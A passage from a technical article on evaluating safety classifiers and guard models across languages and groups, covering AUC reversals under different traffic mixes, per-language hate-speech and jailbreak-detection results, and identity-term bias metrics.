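With two groups, J does worst on an even split and still leads there, so it leads on every two-group mix. The same construction works for any number of groups. In a version with 17 languages, J leads by at least 0.11 on every mix of two languages but trails by 0.11 when all 17 have equal shares.

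### Searching all the mixes

Movahhedrad and colleagues prove that deciding whether one score is at least as good as another at every mix is coNP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can settle all such questions in time polynomial in the number of groups. Anyone can confirm a reversal by computing both AUCs at the mix in question, but ruling out reversals at every mix is hard. The theorem concerns the worst cases, so a buyer with a handful of languages has little reason to worry.

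For up to four groups, their audit method, MixAudit, finds the exact answer. With more groups it checks a grid of mixes, for instance all those in which every share is a multiple of a quarter. A positive result at every grid point proves nothing by itself, because a reversal could lie between the points, so the method subtracts a correction. If each share is a multiple of 1/m, the smallest lead on the grid is γ and the largest lead in any single group is b, then the lead at every mix is at least

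(m × γ − b) / (m − 1)

The audit can therefore certify a winner if its smallest lead on the grid is at least 1/m of its largest lead in a single group. J fails this test on the grid of halves, where its smallest lead is 0.042 and its largest single-group lead is 0.292. The audit would leave the comparison unresolved, which is correct for a grid with no three-group mix.

A finer grid needs a smaller correction but takes longer. For 17 languages, there are 4,845 mixes in steps of a quarter, 5.3 million in steps of a tenth and 7.3 billion in steps of a twentieth.

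### Tests on image and language models

Movahhedrad and colleagues tested error detectors, not safety classifiers. An error detector scores how likely a model's output is to be wrong, so wrong outputs take the place of harmful texts. The mathematics is the same, but the rate of reversals among error detectors is weak evidence of the rate among safety classifiers.

The image test used ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with artificial damage such as blur, noise or fog. ResNet-50, an image classifier, labelled 1,000 photographs damaged in 15 ways at three levels of severity. Four measures of its confidence served as error detectors, which gives six pairs to compare at each severity and 18 in all. Error rates ran from 25% for a mild change in brightness to 93% for severe impulse noise, so a change in the mix could have had a large effect.

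With the damage sorted into four families, one detector beat the other in every family in 15 of the 18 comparisons, and the audit certified all 15 on a separate set of images. With the 15 damage types as separate groups, one detector won in every type in 14 comparisons. On the separate images, the audit certified ten of these, left three unresolved and found a reversal of at least 0.05 in one. That reversal came from a new search of the separate images. None of the worst mixes from the original search produced a reversal of even 0.01 there, so the winner's original lead in every type may have been partly luck.

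Reversals were much more common in the language test. It used 11,019 answers from the language model Stable LM 2 12B to exam questions, school mathematics problems, trivia and questions about a story. Each answer had scores from 35 uncertainty methods, giving 595 pairs of methods to compare. Movahhedrad and colleagues used about half the answers to identify winners and the mixes that might reverse the ranking, then checked both on the other half. In that second half, one method beat the other in all four tasks in 239 comparisons, and the ranking reversed at some mix in 66 of those.

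One of the clearest cases compares a score based on the probability of the whole answer with one that measures how far several sampled answers contradict each other. The probability score led by at least 0.014 in each of the four tasks, but trailed by 0.079 on an even mix of mathematics and trivia. Shifting about 17% of an equal mix of all four tasks from some tasks to others was enough to make it trail by 0.01.

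Many of the reversals depended on how the researchers defined a correct answer. The original labels required an exact match for questions about a story, so a right answer in different words counted as an error. A looser rule changed a third of the labels for that task. Of 62 reversals in the first half of the data, 55 reappeared at the same mix in the second half, but only 13 reappeared under all three definitions of correctness the researchers tried. Comparisons of guard models will probably have a similar problem, since benchmark labels for harm are often wrong or disputed.

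All 66 reversals also appeared on mixes of just two tasks, so checking every pair of tasks would have found them all in these data. Mathematically, though, a reversal can appear on a mix of three groups without appearing on a mix of any two.

An experiment by Cieślak and Łubiński is closer to moderation because it ranks comments by tone. They used GoEmotions, a set of comments labelled for emotion, and counted a comment as a success if it showed neither annoyance nor gratitude. They compared a score for annoyance alone with one that mixed annoyance and gratitude. The annoyance score was better at separating comments without annoyance from annoyed ones, with an AUC of 0.679 against 0.570. But it was worse at ranking successes above all failures, with 0.442 against 0.681.

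Only the mix of failures matters here. If the specialist leads by x on one kind of failure and trails by y on the other, it falls behind once the second kind makes up more than x / (x + y) of all failures. That threshold came to 13%, and 52% of failures in the data showed gratitude but no annoyance. Cieślak and Łubiński chose gratitude after looking at the data, to get a high share, so the example shows that such a reversal can happen with real text, but not that it is typical.

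### Aligning scores across groups

The 66 reversals disappeared when Movahhedrad and colleagues replaced each score with its percentile among all answers to the same task. They fitted the percentiles on one half of the data and applied them to the other. This alignment preserves the order of scores within every task, so each method's within-task AUCs stay the same.

To see why it works, write the AUC in terms of u, the mean percentile of the harmful texts among all texts:

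AUC = (u − p/2) / (1 − p)

Two classifiers tested on the same texts share the same p, so the one with the higher u is ahead. Without alignment, a text's percentile depends on which other groups are present. After alignment, all groups have the same score distribution, so a text at the 95th percentile in its own language is also at the 95th percentile of all traffic, whatever the mix. The overall u is then a plain average of the group values, so a classifier that is ahead in every group is also ahead overall. For X, alignment removes the shift between languages A and B. If harm rates are equal, X then has a pooled AUC of 0.921 and beats Y at every split.

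Alignment does not help when each classifier wins in some groups. In the language test, the winner depended on the mix in 422 of the 595 comparisons before alignment and in 347 after it. Alignment also depends on how well the percentiles transfer to new data. In a smaller replication with the language model Qwen3-1.7B, the same classifier won every task in four comparisons, and one of those four reversed at some mix. The gap at that mix was −0.037 before alignment and −0.026 after it, although the 95% interval for the second figure is −0.056 to 0.005.

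The drawback of alignment is that the scores no longer reflect differences in harm rates. Suppose languages A and B have equal traffic, 1% of texts in A and 10% in B are harmful, and a perfect classifier scores every harmful text above every benign one. Before alignment, moderators who can read 5.5% of all texts would see all the harmful ones. After alignment, they would read the top 5.5% in each language. That covers all the harmful texts in A but only 55% of those in B, or 59% of the total, and most of what they read in A would be benign. Yet the pooled AUC falls only from 1 to 0.98.

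Taking percentiles among benign texts only, as placement values do, avoids this loss because a perfect classifier stays perfect. A classifier that wins in every group also stays ahead overall, provided the benign distributions match across groups. In the language test, the equivalent step was to take percentiles among correct answers, which left one reversal out of 66.

### Comparing two guard models

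For some pairs of guard models, an audit is unnecessary because neither model is better for every group. In the hate-speech tests by Sabadin and colleagues, PolyGuard and the larger Qwen3Guard model both average an AUC of 0.81 over nine languages. PolyGuard leads in English by 0.87 to 0.84, and Qwen3Guard leads in Mandarin by 0.80 to 0.77. If these figures are taken at face value, the better choice depends on the mix of languages in the traffic, but the gaps are small for tests with about 140 hateful sentences per language. Both models beat an open toxicity classifier in every language except Hindi written in Latin script, where they score 0.54 and it scores 0.64.

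If one guard leads in every language, an audit needs both guards' scores for the same texts, and the scores must be fine enough to rank the texts. *TWGuard* (2026) extracts a probability from a guard that returns only a label. Such a probability may be too coarse if the guard reasons before it answers. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of one reasoning guard's scores were at zero or one. The AUC of such a guard describes little more than a single operating point.

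Each text also needs a language label and one harm label that applies to both guards. If the guards follow different policies on insults, for example, the buyer has to decide which policy counts. Every language needs both harmful and benign texts, and a statistical guarantee that covers all mixes at once requires a great many. In simulations of J and K, Movahhedrad and colleagues proved the reversal at equal thirds in none of 500 runs with 2,000 texts per group, 32 of 500 with 8,000, and all 500 with 32,000. Testing a single mix that the buyer names in advance would take far fewer texts.

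The range of mixes, like the declared mix behind a standardised AUC, needs an outside justification. A platform could take the lowest and highest share each language has had in recent years, widen the range for planned expansion, and add its own estimates of harm rates. With a narrower range, one classifier often stays ahead throughout. In the language test, the number of mix-dependent comparisons fell from 422 to 358 when each task had to make up at least 5% of the mix. If harm rates are equal and language A always has between 30% and 70% of the traffic, Y beats X across that whole range, so the buyer can ignore the mixes where X would win.

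The check is easier if the buyer already knows the thresholds at which both guards will run. At fixed thresholds, each guard's overall true and false positive rates are weighted averages of its rates in each language. A guard that catches more harm and raises fewer false alarms in every language is therefore better on both counts at any mix, even if its pooled AUC is lower.

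## Tests of hate-speech and jailbreak classifiers across languages

Most published tests of safety classifiers give error rates at a single threshold. The eleven-language test by Sabadin and colleagues also measures how well each system ranks texts within each language. This can show whether a real classifier's scores all shift in a given language, as in language B of the running example, or whether harmful and benign scores overlap more, as in language C.

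### Five systems and a native-speaker standard

The sentences come from HateCheck, an English test suite for hate-speech detectors, and its successor Multilingual HateCheck, which covers ten more languages. Each language has about 140 sentences of implicit hate and 882 to 973 harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as mentions of minority groups, negated insults and swearing for emphasis. The sentence types are the same in every language, but the sentences are not translations of one another.

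Sabadin and colleagues ran five openly available systems on these sentences. The simplest is a keyword list that flags any sentence containing a listed word. The others are the toxicity classifier, two sizes of Qwen3Guard (0.6 and 8 billion parameters) and PolyGuard, a guard model whose 17 training languages include all 11 in the test.

A low AUC in one language can mean that the classifier handles the language badly or that the sentences in it are hard. To tell these apart, Sabadin and colleagues compared each system with individual native speakers, who had labelled the same sentences when the suites were built. A person gives only a yes or no, so the measure for people is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful sentences they call hateful and the share of harmless ones they call harmless. It is comparable with an AUC because a yes/no answer gives an ROC curve with one point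 between the two corners. The area under the two straight lines through that point is

(1 + TPR − FPR) / 2

which is the balanced accuracy.

| Language | Native speakers (balanced accuracy) | PolyGuard (AUC) | Qwen3Guard 8B (AUC) | Toxicity classifier (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Dutch | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Portuguese | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
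| Spanish | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| French | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Polish | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| German | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Mandarin | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Arabic | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Hindi (Latin script) | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

The systems scored reliably below the native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, by 6 to 55 points. Three of the four exceptions are the guard models in French, where the native speakers often disagreed with the official labels. The fourth is PolyGuard in Dutch. The standard is unusually high in English because the English suite kept only sentences on which most annotators agreed with the label, but the systems also fell reliably short in 46 of the 50 combinations in other languages.

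Native speakers found the Arabic sentences about as easy to classify as the Mandarin ones (0.86 and 0.85), but PolyGuard's AUC is 18 points lower in Arabic than in Mandarin. Harder sentences therefore probably don't explain its low score in Arabic.

### Shifted scores and lost separation

The toxicity classifier, whose scores shift so much between French and Portuguese, mainly shows the first covariate effect. Its AUC is low in every language, between 0.52 and 0.64. With a common threshold of 0.5, the language largely determines which kind of error its speakers get. In languages where the classifier flags more harmless sentences, it tends to miss less hate (rank correlation −0.73 across the eleven languages). A separate threshold for each language could equalise the false positive rates, but the classifier would still be close to useless on these sentences in every language.

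The keyword list has the same problem, in its case because it contains many English words and few that match the Arabic sentences. It flags 53% of the harmless sentences in English and 4% in Arabic, and misses 61% of the implicit hate in English and all of it in Arabic. Its balanced accuracy is between 0.43 and 0.53 in all eleven languages, so a longer list mostly moves it along an ROC curve that is no better than chance.

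The two larger guard models show the second effect. Sabadin and colleagues compared the gap between the best- and worst-served languages with the gap that chance alone would produce if a guard served every language equally:

| Guard model | Gap in false positive rates, in points | Expected by chance | Gap in misses, in points | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 11.2 | 11.6 | 68.6 | 23.5 |
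| PolyGuard | 12.3 | 12.6 | 39.3 | 12.7 |

These guards have roughly the same false positive rate (FPR) in every language at their usual thresholds, so covariate adjustment would change the pooled true positive rate (TPR) at those thresholds very little. But they miss far more hate in some languages than in others, so a user writing in Arabic needs the curve for Arabic. For the toxicity classifier, by contrast, adjustment would remove a large shift unrelated to the content.

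Thresholds explain much of the difference between PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard 8B. In Arabic, both have an AUC of 0.59, but PolyGuard flags 69% of the harmless sentences and misses 16% of the hateful ones, while Qwen3Guard flags 29% and misses 63%. PolyGuard's lower miss rate is therefore not evidence that it understands Arabic better. In English, PolyGuard has a slightly higher AUC, but at its default threshold it flags 61% of the harmless sentences, compared with 26% for Qwen3Guard, so an operator who kept the defaults might well prefer Qwen3Guard.

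PolyGuard's results in Arabic and Hindi show both effects. It ranks sentences poorly in both languages, but it flags fewer of both the hateful and the harmless sentences in Hindi, where it misses 40% of the hate and flags 57% of the harmless sentences. PolyGuard and both sizes of Qwen3Guard have their lowest false positive rates in Hindi, but they also miss more hate there than in any other language. A fairness report that covered only false positives would therefore rank Hindi as the best-served language for all three guards.

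A larger model does not fix the low AUCs in Arabic and Hindi. Between the small Qwen3Guard and the large one, the AUC rises only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stays at 0.54 in Hindi, while the average over the other nine languages rises from 0.65 to 0.81.

The alphabet may partly explain the Hindi results. The Hindi in Multilingual HateCheck is in Latin letters, as it often is online, but a guard that officially supports Hindi may have been trained on little Hindi written that way. For example, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an earlier guard from the developers of HaloGuard 2.0, who told their translation model to write Hindi in its own script, Devanagari, and never in Latin letters. The alphabet can't explain the Arabic results, though, and the toxicity classifier does better than the guards on the same Hindi sentences.

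### Three language mixes, three adjusted AUCs

Sabadin and colleagues do not report an adjusted AUC (AAUC), but we can calculate one by weighting their AUC for each language by that language's share of the harmful texts. The table shows the AAUC for three invented mixes. None of its figures appear in the original paper.

| System | 80% English, 2% in each other language | Equal shares | 20% English, 40% Arabic, 40% Hindi in Latin script |
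|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

PolyGuard's AAUC falls by 22 points between the first mix and the last. The choice of model also matters less in the last mix, where PolyGuard's lead over the small Qwen3Guard shrinks from 14 points to about 4, and its lead over the toxicity classifier shrinks from 31 points to about 4. A developer could truthfully publish any of PolyGuard's three AAUCs, so an AAUC means little unless the harmful mix is published with it.

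These figures are less precise than two decimals suggest. With about 140 hateful sentences in a language, the standard error of one AUC would be between 0.02 and 0.03 if the sentences were independent. They come from only about 20 templates per language, so the true uncertainty is larger. The drop from English to Arabic is still far too large to be noise.

Open abuse is easier to catch on a real platform, and ordinary messages are easier to clear, so these figures are not forecasts of performance there. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard were also used outside their intended task, and Sabadin and colleagues gave PolyGuard each sentence as a user's request with an empty reply. The English suite has been public since 2021, so some systems may have seen it in training, which would inflate their English scores. However, none of the eleven languages is truly short of training data, so the gaps could be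 worse for smaller languages.

The three researchers also have a commercial interest in the result. Sabadin and Harding co-founded Tuteliq, a company that develops systems to detect harmful behaviour in online conversations. Sabadin runs it and Kingston advises it. Their paper argues for judging messages by behaviour instead of vocabulary, which is close to the company's approach. But they didn't test any Tuteliq product, and they published their code and every system's output for each sentence, so others can check the results.

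### Getting a score from a guard model

Some guard models officially return only a label, so researchers must extract a score before they can draw a full ROC curve. *TWGuard* describes how to do this for Llama Guard, Meta's family of guard models, whose answer starts with "safe" or "unsafe". A language model assigns a probability to every possible token before it writes one. If the guard's first token is "unsafe", the score is that token's probability. If the first token is "safe", the score is 1 minus that token's probability, so a text called safe with a probability of 0.97 gets a score of 0.03.

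This rule can put texts in the wrong order unless the two answers share nearly all the probability. Suppose the guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.40 and "safe" 0.35 for one text, and the reverse for another, with the remaining 0.25 spread over other tokens. The first text scores 0.40 and the second 0.60, even though the guard gives the first a higher probability of being unsafe. Dividing the probability of "unsafe" by the sum of the two, as the guard of Calvi and colleagues does, gives 0.53 and 0.47, which is the right order.

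For guards with more than two labels, a researcher must also choose how to combine the label probabilities into one score. With Qwen3Guard's three levels, the score can be the probability of "unsafe" alone or the sum of the probabilities of "unsafe" and "controversial", and the two scores may rank texts differently. The guard in *HaloGuard 1.0* chooses among 75 labels, each combining a verdict with a type of harm. Its natural harm score is the total probability of all the unsafe labels. The probability of the top label alone would be misleading, because a clearly harmful prompt that fits three categories equally well might have no label with a probability above one third.

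All these methods need the model's probabilities. If a commercial service returns only a verdict, outsiders can measure one operating point, or two if the service has a strict and a lenient setting.

### What one operating point can establish

*HaloGuard 1.0* reports both error rates by language group, but at only one operating point. The guard checks users' prompts and comes in two sizes, 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters.

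| Language group | 0.8B: benign flagged | 0.8B: harmful missed | 4B: benign flagged | 4B: harmful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| European | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

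The Indic and Southeast Asian groups probably contain one language each. The paper describes the table as an internal evaluation, but its overall averages match an average over the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, a public benchmark of mostly translated prompts. Hindi is the only Indic language in that benchmark, and Thai is the only Southeast Asian one.

In the table, where English has the same kind of prompts as the other languages, its false positive rate is 22.1%, and the guard does about as well in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic as in English. Only Hindi and Thai stand out. The text of the paper reports far more false alarms in every other group than in English because it uses an English rate of 4.3%, which comes from seven different English benchmarks. The gap between the two English rates shows that the choice of benign prompts can affect the false positive rate as much as a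 change of language.

In Hindi, the small guard flags more than two thirds of harmless prompts and has an F1 of 66 out of 100. The published rates imply that about 43% of the test prompts are harmful, so a guard that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 60.

The guard's false positive and false negative rates are both higher in Hindi than in English. The threshold alone cannot explain this, because moving along a single ROC curve never raises both error rates. The guard must therefore separate the classes less well in Hindi, unless the translations or labels are faulty.

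When one error rate is higher and the other lower, comparing them does not show whether accuracy differs. In the European languages the guard flags fewer harmless prompts than in English and misses slightly more harmful ones. The languages could share one ROC curve, with a higher effective threshold for the European languages, or they could have different curves. The same uncertainty applies to the two model sizes in Hindi. The larger guard flags 60.7% of harmless prompts, compared with 68.5% for the smaller one, but misses 9.3% of harmful prompts, compared with 5.8%, so it may just flag less often without being more accurate.

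Even where the comparison proves that separation is worse, it doesn't show how much worse. If an ROC curve is concave, the lowest curve through a given point consists of two straight lines, and the area under it is the balanced accuracy, which is 0.63 for the small guard in Hindi. The highest possible curve is the straight line from the top right corner through the point to the vertical axis, with an area of 0.91. An AUC of 0.63 would mean the guard is nearly useless for Hindi, while with an AUC of 0.91, a higher threshold for Hindi might solve much of the problem. The developers set a separate threshold for each type of harm, but the paper reports no thresholds by language.

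The paper attributes the two weak groups' results to their training data, where it says harmful examples are scarcest. Its own figures contradict this, since harmful prompts make up 28.7% of the Indic training data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, compared with 26.7% for European languages and 25.4% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

An earlier mistake by the same developers is a more convincing example of how language can shift scores. They first translated only harmful prompts, so almost every training example in a non-Latin script was harmful. The resulting guard scored the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. The developers then added translations of harmless prompts in every language, which reduced the problem but did not remove it.

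### Prompts, replies and jailbreak attempts

A change in the style of the text can have the same ambiguous effect as a change of language. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BABELSAFE*, built a test in 13 language settings from the AI laws and official guidelines of 13 jurisdictions. It has direct prompts, prompts that hide the same kind of request in professional or bureaucratic language, chatbot replies, and harmful prompts with an added jailbreak attempt, meaning text intended to get them past a guard. The first three categories also include harmless texts. The table shows five of the 13 guard models:

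| Guard model | Direct prompts: TPR / FPR | Disguised prompts: TPR / FPR | Replies: TPR / FPR | Jailbreak attempts: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 67% / 22% | 21% / 2% | 24% / 17% | 8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 44% / 6% | 4% / 0% | 3% / 0% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 94% / 27% | 72% / 0% | 44% / 0% | 43% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 46% / 46% | 47% / 45% | 45% / 45% | 44% |
| BabelGuard 7B | 99% / 6% | 97% / 19% | 49% / 0% | 92% |

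PolyGuard's F1 falls from 0.71 on direct prompts to 0.34 on disguised ones. Its false positive rate falls along with its detection rate, as it would if all disguised prompts got lower scores. If scores are normal with equal spread in both classes, the harmful and harmless means are 1.21 standard deviations apart for direct prompts and 1.25 for disguised ones, so PolyGuard separates the classes about equally well in both styles. Under the same assumption, a lower threshold that flagged 22% of harmless disguised prompts would catch about 68% of the harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude instead that disguised prompts are harder, but they report only PolyGuard's verdicts, and checking either explanation would require its probabilities.

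The uncertainty is even greater for Qwen3Guard, because a detection rate of 4% with a false positive rate near zero is compatible with almost any AUC above 0.52. PolyGuard's results on replies are more informative because its detection and false positive rates are nearly equal. If its ROC curve is concave, its AUC on replies lies between 0.54 and 0.65, so no threshold would make it work well on them.

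The test has no harmless counterparts to its jailbreak attempts, so it can measure only the detection rate for them. Llama Guard 3 1B detects 44% and PolyGuard 8%, but this gap doesn't show that Llama Guard is better at recognizing jailbreaks. In the other categories it flags about 45% of both harmless and harmful texts, so random flagging at that rate would detect about as many attempts. A fair test would add harmless prompts written in the same unusual style as the jailbreak attempts. Each attempt's placement value would then be the share of those harmless prompts that score above it. A guard could not do well on this test just by flagging anything that looks odd.

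BabelGuard's lead also warrants caution because Zhao and colleagues trained it partly on prompts produced in the same way as the test prompts. During the test, they gave it and gpt-oss-safeguard the rule that each text might break, while the other guards had to rely on their own policies, which may not cover everything in a national AI law. Five language models labeled the texts, and at least four had to agree on each label. Individual human annotators agreed with these labels 83% of the time on disguised prompts and jailbreak attempts, but only 73% on replies.

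Zhao and colleagues test many languages but report results by language only for BabelGuard, and only as F1. Across languages, F1 ranges from 0.95 to 0.99 for direct prompts, from 0.88 to 0.93 for disguised ones and from 0.62 to 0.68 for replies. These narrow ranges are encouraging for a guard trained on all 13 settings, but they can't show whether its scores shift between languages. F1 also depends on the share of harmful texts in each language.

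### Varieties of one language

Languages are not uniform groups either. Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *SalamahBench*, wrote out 8,270 harmful prompts in standard Arabic and in the Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan varieties. They gave the prompts to Arabic chatbots and used guard models to judge whether the replies were harmful. The guards disagreed widely about the same replies:

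| Guard model | Fanar 2: replies flagged | Karnak 1: replies flagged | ALLaM 2: replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, counting "controversial" | 9.2% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3Guard, "unsafe" only | 4.2% | 9.1% | 1.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 2.7% | 8.8% | 1.5% |
| PolyGuard | 1.7% | 0.8% | 2.0% |

Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard rank Karnak as the least safe chatbot, while PolyGuard ranks it as the safest. When Abdelnasser and colleagues compared the guards with human labels, PolyGuard caught only 6.7% of the replies that people judged unsafe, so its ranking deserves little trust. On Arabic hate speech, PolyGuard caught 84% of the implicit hate, but the tasks differ too much to say whether it gives replies lower scores in general or cannot recognise harmful ones.

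The main comparison between varieties uses the stricter Qwen3Guard setting, with each category of harm counting equally. For Karnak, the share of flagged replies rises from 21.5% in standard Arabic to 26.6% in Lebanese. For ALLaM it falls from 7.4% in standard Arabic to 5.8% in Egyptian. Abdelnasser and colleagues interpret such changes as changes in the chatbots' safety. But if π is the share of replies that are truly harmful, then

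share flagged = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

and a change in any of the three quantities can move the result. Suppose 20% of Karnak's replies in standard Arabic are harmful and the guard catches 80% of them. The 21.5% then implies a false positive rate of about 7%. The Lebanese figure could mean that 27% of the replies are harmful, or that the harmful share is still 20% and the guard's false positive rate has risen to 13%. Human labels for a sample of replies in each variety would settle the matter.

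The *TWGuard* study covers Mandarin as people use it in Taiwan. It retrained Llama Guard 3 on about 16,000 Taiwanese prompts and tested the original and retrained versions on 665 others, 133 of them harmful. The original missed 58 of the harmful prompts (44%) and flagged 14 of the 532 harmless ones (2.6%). The retrained version missed 6% of the harmful prompts and flagged 0.2% of the harmless ones.

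Both error rates fell, so a change of threshold cannot explain the improvement. The area under the precision-recall curve, which the researchers calculated from first-token probabilities, also rose from 0.654 to 0.970. Like the AUC, this area measures ranking over all thresholds, but it depends on the share of harmful texts, and a random ranking would score about 0.20 on this test. The training and test prompts came from the same collection, so the gain elsewhere is probably smaller. On ToxicChat, a separate set of real conversations, F1 rose from 0.54 to 0.65.

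The errors had causes specific to Taiwan. About 69% of the harmful prompts that the original guard missed were phrased as mock questions, a style common on Taiwanese internet forums. Qwen3Guard in its strict setting flagged 21 harmless prompts, 18 of them about politics, including a request for a neutral speech in the voice of Taiwan's president. A single AUC for Mandarin would average over such regional differences.

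The correct label, as well as the score, sometimes depends on the place. According to *TWGuard*, a prompt about same-sex marriage may need different labels in Singapore and Taiwan. Covariate adjustment measures how well the score finds harmful texts, assuming that the reasons they are harmful are known. If two places have different rules, researchers must first label the texts separately under each.

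### Whether anyone has used the adjusted curve

No published evaluation of a safety classifier appears to report a covariate-adjusted ROC curve. Sabadin and colleagues come closest, reporting an AUC for each language but no average weighted by each language's share of the harmful examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* averages error rates over languages at one operating point, and Zhao and colleagues pool the languages for every guard except their own.

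Sabadin and colleagues published the outputs for each sentence, so a researcher could draw a first covariate-adjusted ROC curve by converting each score into its percentile among harmless sentences in the same language. The curve would be least reliable at the low false positive rates that matter most in practice. For most languages the guards processed about 418 harmless sentences, so the threshold for a false positive rate of 1% would depend on the four with the highest scores. Developers' internal test sets are usually much larger, and the calculation for them would take a few lines of code.

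Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, studied a similar problem in chatbots using a different statistical method. They analysed 1.9 million replies to harmful prompts in ten languages with a model from educational testing, in which refusal depends on the chatbot's general safety, the difficulty of the prompt, the difficulty of the language and any extra difficulty of that prompt in that language. Contrary to the usual expectation, 22 of 61 chatbot configurations failed most often in English. But because all the prompts were harmful, the analysis cannot separate better recognition of harm in Bengali, for example, from a tendency to refuse more of everything in Bengali, which would require harmless prompts in the same languages.

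## Dialect and identity groups in labelled comments

Researchers have reported group-specific AUCs for content moderation since the late 2010s. Most come from Jigsaw, a Google sister company whose Perspective service scores comments for toxicity. Jigsaw's researchers grouped comments by the identities they mention, such as "gay" or "Muslim". Other researchers later grouped comments by the writer's dialect, which is harder to establish.

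### From pinned AUC to three separate AUCs

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) studied a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. It gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, so the classifier had learned to associate the word itself with toxicity.

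Computing a separate AUC for each identity term can fail to reveal that a term raises scores, because raising all scores in a group equally leaves the AUC within that group unchanged. Dixon and colleagues invented an example in which comments contain the word "tall", "average" or "short", and those with "short" get much higher scores. The AUC is 0.93 in all three groups. They proposed a pinned AUC, which is a single AUC computed on a mixture of equal numbers of comments from one group and from the whole dataset. The pinned AUC is 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two groups.

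A pinned AUC is a pooled AUC, so it changes with the share of harmful comments in each group. Suppose comments that mention a rare identity term score like texts in language B of the running example, and all others score like texts in language A. If the harm rate is the same in both groups, the pinned AUC for the term is about 0.90. If half the comments with the term are harmful but only a tenth of the others are, it rises to 0.94, although the classifier has not changed. The Jigsaw team acknowledged in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) that the measure can hide bias when the shares of harmful and harmless comments are not carefully controlled.

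Real comments have very unequal shares. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, collected 1.8 million online comments, of which 8% were toxic. Among those that mentioned gay or lesbian people, 28% were. They replaced the pinned AUC with three others, two of which compare one group with the "background", meaning all other comments:

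- The subgroup AUC is the chance that a harmful comment from the group scores above a benign one from the same group.
- The BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) is the chance that a harmful background comment scores above a benign comment from the group.
- The BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) is the chance that a harmful comment from the group scores above a benign background comment.

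These are familiar quantities under other names. The subgroup AUC is the area under the covariate-specific ROC curve, and the other two are cross-group AUCs like those of Kallus and Zhou. We can calculate all three from the small example with ten messages per language, taking A as the background and B or C as the group:

| Group | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (all scores 0.20 higher) | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
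| C (harmful scores 0.20 lower) | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The BPSN AUC for B compares the five harmful messages in A with the five benign ones in B, which makes 25 pairs. The harmful message scores higher in 15 pairs and ties in one, which counts as half, so the AUC is 15.5/25 = 0.62. A low BPSN AUC with a good subgroup AUC suggests that the classifier scores the group's messages too high, causing false alarms. A low subgroup AUC suggests that it separates harmful from benign messages poorly within the group.

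None of the three AUCs depends on the group's own harm rate, which fixes the flaw in the pinned AUC. But the background mixes many groups, so the BPSN and BNSP AUCs still change if that mix changes.

Borkan and colleagues tried the measures on two versions of Perspective, using simple template sentences. In the first version, the word "homosexual" had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 and a BPSN AUC of 0.43, so a harmless sentence with the word usually outscored a toxic sentence without it. After Jigsaw added harmless training examples, the BPSN AUC rose to 0.91. On real comments, the improvement was mostly in short ones, where the added examples were concentrated.

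Jigsaw also ran a public competition on Kaggle, a data-science site. *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) describes the competition's scoring, which combined the AUCs of nine identity groups using a power mean. A power mean with a negative power lies between the equal-weight average and the lowest group AUC.

### Groups mentioned and groups writing

A comment that mentions Muslims may come from a Muslim, a friend or someone attacking Muslims. Dixon and colleagues grouped comments by content because platforms often know nothing about who wrote them. A good BPSN AUC for "Muslim" therefore does not show that the classifier treats Muslim writers well. A tweet in African American English (AAE) may also mention no identity at all.

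*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Google, with more than five million queries. The services still often relied on identity terms to predict hate speech. They flagged too many reclaimed slurs and replies that objected to hate, and missed too much implicit hate. Some of the models dated from 2023, so their successors may do better.

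### The first studies of African American English

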